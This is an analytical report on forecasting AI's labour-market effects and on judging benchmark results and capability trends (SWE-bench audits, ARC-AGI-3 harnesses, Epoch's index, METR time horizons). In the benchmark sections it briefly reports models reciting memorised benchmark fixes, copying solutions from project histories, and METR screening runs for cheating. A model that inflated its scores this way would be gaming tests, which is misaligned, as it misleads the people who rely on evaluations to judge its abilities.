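The federal shutdown of October and November 2025 left a permanent gap in the US unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could collect October's job count late because employers keep payroll records, but it could not go back and interview households about a week in October. It published no unemployment rate for that month, the first such gap since the monthly series began in 1948. The rate for October 2026 will have no year-earlier figure to compare with, so a twelve-month average that includes the gap has only eleven months of data.

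Political pressure is another concern. On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a report revised job gains for May and June down by a combined 258,000. He called the figures rigged but offered no evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, criticised the dismissal. Career staff compile the estimates, which the commissioner does not control.

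The dismissal gives future commissioners a personal stake in the results, so official surveys deserve a somewhat lower rating for independence than before. It is not evidence that later figures are false. Forecasters can check the official totals against state unemployment-insurance records and private payroll data. If the totals kept differing from both in the direction the government preferred, forecasters would have reason to trust them less.

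### The dispute over young workers

Most economists who have studied the question agree that AI had not caused widespread job losses by mid-2026. They disagree about AI's effect on people in their early twenties, who are the most likely to be looking for a first job.

Using records from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers' jobs in the exposed occupations disappeared.

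*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found a similar pattern in government records that link employers to their employees, but *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual rise in unemployment in the household survey. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, used the same survey to ask whether Americans were changing occupations faster than they had when computers and the internet spread. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested remote work as a rival explanation for weak hiring of junior staff.

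| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers | Ages 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap by June 2026 |
| *You're (not) Hired* | Linked employer and employee records | Ages 22–24 in more and less exposed industries, state by state | 12% fall in the most exposed fifth over ten quarters |
| Fairlie and Wu | Household survey, June to August 2026 | Graduates aged 22–25 against earlier summers, older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment |
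| Yale Budget Lab | Household survey | Change in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT and in earlier waves of technology | Slightly faster change, some of which began before ChatGPT |
| Lambert and Schindler | Online professional profiles and job postings | AI exposure and remote work as predictors of junior hiring | Much weaker link to AI after allowing for remote work |
| Hernæs and Kostøl | Norwegian register, private sector | Most and least exposed occupations since October 2022 | Growth of 0.1% and 0.3% |

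Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve see some effect of AI on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but call the overall evidence small and mixed. At the Dallas Fed, Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found that AI exposure was linked to falling employment only among younger workers, and inferred only a slight effect on total unemployment.

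The studies disagree partly because some measure jobs and others measure unemployment. If a graduate who would once have become a programmer takes a hotel job instead, she widens the gap in the ADP data, but the household survey counts her as employed. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports a related explanation from Fairlie and Wu, that ADP's records reflect how many jobs exist, while unemployment also depends on how many people want them. Unemployment among recent graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% for summers since 2022.

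Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the wider measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either. The difference from the ADP study is therefore probably not due to graduates giving up their search, though it could still be due to graduates taking jobs in other occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports that Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), also using the household survey, found that unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations. That finding is also compatible with a fall in the number of exposed jobs.

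The sample of ADP's clients overrepresents large American firms and exposed occupations, and includes very few firms with under ten employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. At ADP's clients, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024. In the Census survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

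The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the differences were 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the most exposed occupations grew more slowly in the ADP data but much faster in the Census survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 responses explain some of this disagreement. The ADP result is therefore credible for white-collar industries, but the evidence does not support applying the 19% gap to all young American workers.

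Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. In the sample that Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer, the most exposed fifth of occupations lost 18 points relative to the least exposed, but only 9 after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation. If graduate jobs are shrinking because AI handles book knowledge well, this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. But if the cause is the pandemic's disruption of students' education, the unadjusted figure wrongly attributes that effect to AI. The data can't show which explanation is right, so 9 to 18 points is a fairer summary than either number alone.

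Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the decline came too early to attribute to AI. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, which presents their work, dates almost half of the decline in the occupations the Stanford study highlights to before June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. In September 2023, fewer than 4% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

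Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the change predates ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and the decline continued after interest rates had peaked. The objection is strong against the claim that AI caused the sudden drop in early 2023, but weaker against an effect that grew as adoption spread.

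The choice of starting year matters. In *AI and the US labour market*, an analysis for the European Central Bank, Moder and Pommer found that US employment in occupations at high risk of replacement by AI fell by more than 4% from 2019 to 2025, while employment in low-risk occupations grew by 13%. Generative AI can't explain any of that gap that opened before late 2022.

Several sources support remote work as a rival to AI in explaining the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Firms may avoid hiring beginners whom they can't train in person. The Daily Upside reports that the New York Fed attributed 64% of the rise to remote work. Unemployment in this group rose from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% in 2022–2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was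 possible.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with ADP data and still found that AI exposure predicted a falling share of junior hires. They think the two studies' results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler also classed workers as junior by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to use age. Remote work and AI may overlap as causes, since firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

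Interest rates appear to matter less. In Tucker's analysis, they could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment, but not the rapid drop in hiring. His study deserves particular weight in a forecast limited to public records because it uses government data. ADP's records are private, although the Stanford team publishes results derived from them every month.

### Better data

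Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover all employment at frequent intervals and include ages and occupations. Norway's register comes close and has no sampling error, but it shows little sign of the American pattern. Employment of young workers fell in selected occupations such as software development. Across all occupations, however, the estimated relative decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth was zero, although the estimate was imprecise.

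Norway's strong employment protection is a doubtful explanation. Hernæs and Kostøl cite a study of 39 countries in which AI exposure reduced job postings more where protection was stricter. They also cite Swedish research that found a 5.5% fall for young workers in the most exposed occupations, and Danish research that ruled out effects above 2% from adopting AI chatbots at work.

The United States could move towards a register without a new survey. Employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, and a long-standing proposal would add the worker's occupation. This would raise employers' costs, and the figures would still arrive months late, but 36 respondents would no longer have to represent an entire profession. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead asked the statistical agencies to study AI using data they already collect,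 which is cheaper but can't supply missing occupations. Some legislators want to go further and require firms to report job losses that the firms attribute to AI.

Linking answers to the Census Bureau's questions on AI use to employment records would also help, but would not prove cause and effect. The economist Anders Humlum, quoted by Infobae, says that the firms spending most on AI subscriptions also hire the most. AI may be helping them to grow, or growing firms may buy more of everything.

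### Why labour data lag

Even perfect statistics would show AI's effects late, because most firms still use AI little and those that have adopted it usually cut hiring before they cut staff. In the ADP data, the gap for young workers came from reduced hiring. Separations (departures for any reason) fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Reduced hiring of one age group barely affects total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them started the period in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes at most 0.1 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.6%, of all employment over three and a half years, while total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. As a share of employment, the loss is also about the same size as the bureau's latest benchmark revision.

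In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that productivity can also lag because a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use and keep improving, pays off only after firms have redesigned their work around it. The redesign is an investment, but national accounts mostly do not record it as one.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a day. If the firm assigns five of them to reorganise the work around AI, output drops to 95 and measured productivity falls by 5%, although the firm is building something valuable. Later the same 100 employees make 110 units, and measured productivity rises 16% from its low point, partly because the statistics never counted the earlier investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity looks like a J. The three economists estimated that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software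 would have put US productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

A forecaster can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing number by saying the upturn is still to come. The argument is testable only if the forecaster gives a date for the upturn and can point to some sign of the hidden investment in the meantime, such as spending on training or staff moved to redesigning work. An early upturn would not prove the argument. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the change began before generative AI spread.

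Other causes affect employment at the same time. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) treats the low overall hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed related young people's employment to several factors at once, including total labour demand, immigration and demand for AI skills. They attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*. This third can't be added to the New York Fed's 64% for remote work, because the two studies cover different ages and periods. The skills measure also reflects what employers asked for in job postings, not whether AI did the work.

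### Reading a flat series

A flat series is strong evidence against large effects but very weak evidence against small ones. With the illustrative group of 1,500 respondents, the survey has a 90% chance of showing no significant change if unemployment has not changed, and about a 77% chance if AI has raised it by one point. The likelihood ratio is 0.77 / 0.90, or 0.86, which lowers a 30% belief in the one-point rise to 27%. For a three-point rise, the chance of showing no significant change is about 18% and the ratio is 0.2, so the same 30% belief falls to about 8%.

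Flat totals in 2026 make it unlikely that AI was quickly replacing workers across the whole economy. But they are consistent with fewer openings in a few occupations, workers moving into jobs less exposed to AI, and job losses offset by hiring elsewhere.

Flat employment figures become more informative as AI adoption spreads. When fewer than 4% of firms used AI, almost any forecast implied steady employment. At 22%, a forecast of rapid displacement should start to imply visible effects on people entering the labour market. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may have been the first year with enough AI use at work to detect an effect on recent graduates, and that the classes of 2027 and later could be harder hit. The household survey for summer 2027 will be a better test, and its results should be available by September 2027.

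## Checking that a benchmark result can be reproduced

A developer can publish benchmark results on the day it releases a model, long before the model could affect employment. But the developer often runs the tests itself and gains from a high score, so other people need enough information to check the result, not just a percentage and the name of the benchmark.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
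|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | An outside group | Only the developer |
| Which version of the tasks? | A dated or numbered version with a list of changes | The benchmark's name alone |
| Could developers have seen the tasks? | The tasks are unpublished, or newer than the model's training data | The tasks and answers are on public websites |
| Which harness and budget? | Named software, with limits on time, text or cost | A different harness for each model |
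| How many tasks and attempts? | Both numbers, with a margin of error | The best of several runs |
| How were answers graded? | By a method that outsiders have reviewed | By an AI judge that nobody has checked |
| Has an outsider got the same score? | Yes, with a separate set-up | Nobody else can run the test |

The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and prompts. Many scores are published without such details. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected results for more than 22,000 models in 31 reporting formats. Averaged across the formats, only 27% of results named the service or software that ran the model, and only 23% gave the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

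### Who ran the test, and on which version

Developers' own scores are often accurate. Epoch AI compared them with its own reruns on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most matched closely, and systematic exaggeration was rare. In one exception, Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI averaged 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI blamed the gap on differences in settings but could not identify them, because testers often don't report their prompts and temperatures.

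This record is better evidence that developers report scores accurately than that they report all of them. A developer can publish only correct scores and still leave out the tests on which its model did badly. GPQA is also a simple question-and-answer test. Epoch AI found that the harness has a huge effect on agentic tests, in which a model takes many actions to finish a task, so developers and outsiders have more room to disagree about those results.

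The version matters because even expert-written tests can contain errors for a long time. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 50 problems originally in Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. If the grading software had rejected the right answer to all 19, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the old version. A model's score could therefore rise between the two versions without any improvement in the model.

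### Open and private tasks

Anyone can inspect an open test, but a model may have been trained on the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the model is given a description of a fault and must write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. The original human fixes are on public websites, so they may be in the model's training data.

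OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about every task to see what they remembered. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not show how much contamination affected scores. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added.

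Private tasks reduce the risk of contamination, but outsiders can't check them. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so few people outside the project could have noticed the errors. Making tasks public doesn't guarantee that people will check them closely, either. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit.

A private test also requires trust in everyone who has access to it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. It could train on them or use them to choose between methods, and outsiders could not directly tell. Funding may also make a test maker reluctant to publish results that embarrass its funder. Epoch AI, which makes FrontierMath, discloses OpenAI's funding and access and has published its own errors. That is a good sign, although correcting wrong answers tends to raise every developer's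 scores, including OpenAI's.

A forecaster can ask for separate scores on the problems OpenAI holds and the problems it has never had. If OpenAI's models beat their rivals by much more on the first group, access to those problems has probably helped them. This check is limited because testing a model through its developer's online service sends the questions to the developer's computers.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a compromise between public and secret tasks. It collects problems from programming contests as they take place, before solutions appear online. Outsiders can inspect the problems afterwards, and a model trained earlier can't have seen them. But each new batch is small and soon becomes old.

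### Harness and budget

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize tested the same model on the same hidden games with two setups. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue. ARC Prize tested Astra with both setups at six levels of reasoning effort. Results for four of those levels appear below, with the cost of each test to the nearest thousand dollars.

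| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The famous scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At equal effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 80 points, far more than changing the effort did within the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps.

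OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI argued that the official harness made the model work out each game again after every move, which is not how customers use it. People taking the test can remember their own thoughts, which supports OpenAI's point.

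ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all developers alike and because a future general AI should be able to cope with it. Both arguments are reasonable, but the choice of score depends on the forecast. The Standard score is better for comparing developers, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get. ARC Prize now publishes both, with labels.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from another harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. This made Astra's score look 13 times as high as Sol's, when it was 8 times as high with both models on the Standard harness.

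A percentage score can also measure more than the share of tasks completed. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many games a model finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored about 48%, even though people can solve all the games.

### Attempts and sampling error

The same model can get different scores on the same tasks. *LiveMCPBench*, a test of how well models use software tools, has 95 tasks and an AI judge that writes a new marking scheme for each run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one unchanged set-up, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, the scores of two models tested once each would have to differ by about 15 points before a reader could be fairly confident that one was better. Averaging five runs of each model would reduce the required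 gap to about 7 points.

Extra attempts can also inflate a score. Some developers count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

Even a perfectly repeatable score has sampling error, because the tasks are only a sample of the problems a test maker could have chosen. This matters for a forecast about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, which more than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve. In mid-2025, every model that Zheng and colleagues tested scored 0% on them. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, asked its panel to predict the best score on these problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

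According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025. A reader commented below the article that there were only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval for small tests like this. The usual margin of error relies on an approximation that works poorly with few questions, and it shrinks to zero if a model gets everything right or everything wrong. With a score of p on n problems, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is:

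interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.461 ± 0.271) / 1.256 ≈ 0.15 to 0.58

GPT-5.2's underlying success rate on similar problems could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The experts' 14% is just outside this range, but inside the 12% to 62% range from the Clopper-Pearson interval, a method Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious.

The experts' forecast of 14% was too low, regardless of sampling error. They were predicting the best recorded score, and the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

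A claim about ability is harder to support. If GPT-5.2's true success rate were 14%, it would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time. Compared with a true rate of 14%, solving exactly five is about six times as likely at 33% and about three times as likely at 20%. The result is therefore good evidence that the model was better than 14%, but weak evidence of how much better. It also doesn't establish that AI reached the experts' 2030 level four years early. If we start with no view about the true rate, the probability that it exceeds a third is only about 55%.

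The best score on a leaderboard is likely to be partly due to luck. If ten models each had a true success rate of 14%, and their luck were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one solved five or more of 15 problems. The real chance is lower, because models tend to fail on the same problems. The four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, which makes a real improvement more likely. Testing on more problems would give a more precise estimate. A score of 50 out of 150, for example, would narrow the confidence interval to between 26% and 41%.

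### How answers were graded

Automatic grading can produce the same wrong result every time. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests accepted only one way of writing a correct fix. One required a function name that was not in the task description. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

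The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI chose to examine, which were more likely to have faults. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If those were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Higher scores could then reflect remembered details of the tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included details from the software's release notes.

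OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Both groups looked only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed broken tasks among the rest.

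Among these faults, overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting good fixes, while tests that check too little raise them by accepting incomplete ones. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Copying may also have raised scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

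OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, since it competes on these tests and benefits if people blame a model's failures on the tasks. But both sets of tasks are public, so its critics can check the faults it describes.

### Repeating a run and reproducing a finding

An outsider can repeat a run by using the same model, tasks, harness and settings. If the scores match, the original score is less likely to have come from a mistake or a lucky run. Reproducing a finding means testing the same claim with a new set-up, such as another harness or fresh tasks of the same kind, which can show whether the result depended on the original set-up.

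Repeating a benchmark run exactly is hard. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests and compared the results with published records, question by question. In one test, the same instructions selected different examples because other software had changed the order of the data. In another, one model's official answers were blank and had scored zero, but the rerun produced real answers. *Every Eval Ever* also cites scores of 63.7% and 48.8% for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on the same general-knowledge test. The scores differed because of the harnesses, the software used to run the test.

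*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) states that researchers often fail to report which program ran the model, and assume without evidence that such programs are interchangeable. Epoch AI makes its runs easier to check by publishing the prompt, answer and score for each question, and recording the exact version of the code.

A benchmark result can be reproducible even when the benchmark is flawed. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4. This was good evidence that OpenAI had reported the scores accurately, but it could not reveal that many of the tasks were broken. A similar result on new tasks is more useful for forecasting capability than another match on the old ones.

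### When to accept a developer's own score

Waiting for outside confirmation of every score would slow a forecast, and most developers' scores seem to be accurate. A forecaster can reasonably accept a developer's score provisionally if the developer states the task version, harness, budget, and number of tasks and attempts, and if at least one outside group can run the test. The forecaster should also set a deadline, such as three months. If an outsider publishes a score by then, it replaces the developer's. If nobody does, the forecaster removes the developer's score and reverses its effect on the forecast.

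An unconfirmed benchmark score should move the forecast less than a confirmed one would. A simple discount is to use the square root of the likelihood ratio. For example, if a confirmed score would have a ratio of 3, it would raise a 30% probability to 56%. The unconfirmed score would have a ratio of about 1.7 and raise the same 30% to 43%. The square root is only a rule of thumb, and the discount should be smaller for a developer with a good record of confirmed scores.

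OpenAI's 38.3% result for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a good candidate for reproduction in July 2026, because OpenAI described its settings and anyone could play the public games. Five weeks later, ARC Prize tested a newer model on hidden games with similar settings and also found a large improvement. That supported OpenAI's claim about the harness, but an outsider would still have to run GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce the 38.3%.

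## Turning benchmark results into a trend

A single benchmark rarely gives a long series of useful scores. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later OpenAI claimed 98%, and the benchmark could no longer separate the best models. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 3% to over 90% in about the same amount of time. Errors in the original Tier 4 explain little of the rise in its scores. Even if errors had made 19 of the 50 problems unsolvable, the early 5% would equal only about 8% of the remaining 31.

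A benchmark is informative only while its tasks are neither far too hard nor far too easy for current models. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. A forecaster who followed FrontierMath alone would see scores stay flat for years, climb suddenly and then level off. Epoch AI and METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, have each found a way to track progress over a longer period.

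### Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each AI model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope of score against capability depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a model that can solve one needs only a little more capability to solve most of them.

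The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 4. The capabilities are the paper's own estimates.

| AI model | Capability | Score on an easier benchmark (D = 1.5) | Score on a harder benchmark (D = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 91% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 65% |

Capability rises by about half a unit from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and again from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, but scores on the harder benchmark rise by 13 points the first time and nearly 50 the second. On the easier benchmark, GPT-5 scores almost 100%, so it has little room to improve. If we had only GPT-4's score on the easier benchmark and GPT-5's on the harder one, the two models would look similar, at 60% and 65%. GPT-4.5 has scores on both, which show how much harder one benchmark is than the other.

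The real data have many such gaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Because this zero point is arbitrary, a capability of 2.6 is not twice a capability of 1.3. The published ECI uses the same method with different units.

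Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The fit did not use release dates, so the method did not assume this steady rise. At that pace, scores on a benchmark with a slope of 4 would take about two years to go from 10% to 90%. Scores on Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 rose further in less time. Their slopes may be steeper, progress may have been faster since the paper, or developers may have focused on those kinds of problem. The history of a single benchmark is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

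The index gives each model a single number, which hides differences in their strengths. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate while nearly every score on it is close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of the five authors, which lowers its mark for independence, but the code is public, so anyone can refit the index.

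Refitting with each new batch of scores can change the estimates for old models, just as revisions change past economic data. A change over two years is therefore more reliable evidence for a forecaster than a small gap between two rival models.

The index can rise faster even if some skills do not improve faster. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

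### METR's time horizon

METR's series uses a unit people can interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time skilled humans typically take on tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

To measure it, METR first pays professionals to attempt each task against the clock. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as having about five years' experience on average in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI model then gets six runs at each task, software scores the results, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model, where p is its chance of success on a task that takes a human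 t minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). The number b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it is small enough that the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that b is about 0.4. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes.

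A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI models usually finish a task several times faster than people, so the horizon is not how long a model can work alone. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

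The logarithm in METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially. But METR places GPT-4 at about 4 minutes, near the start of the range where difficulty barely changed, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 may reflect tasks that took people longer without being much harder for AI.

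METR's series and the index broadly agree. Ho and colleagues used some of METR's models to fit a formula for the horizon, in minutes, and checked it on the others:

horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. METR's two estimates were 2.3 hours and, on its newer tasks, 3.6 hours. A rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. The agreement makes it less likely that either series is merely produced by its method. It is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations, because both series rely on well-defined tasks with answers that software can check.

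### Three doubling times

Small differences in the doubling time lead to very different forecasts. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The last column of the table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, if the newer fit held.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
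|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | January 2027 |

The starting point is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026 and whose time horizon METR estimated at 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167 / 12), or about 3.8, doublings. Multiplying by each doubling time gives 747, 497 or 337 days.

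Over a year, the three rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 or 17. The longest window has the most data, but old models such as GPT-2 affect its estimate of how fast current ones improve. The shortest window is more relevant if something changed in 2024, but it contains few models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. Someone who picks that window because recent results seem to show fast progress is also using those results twice, to choose the window and to measure the speed.

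The trend depends on the choice of tasks as well as the time window. The new task set made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones.

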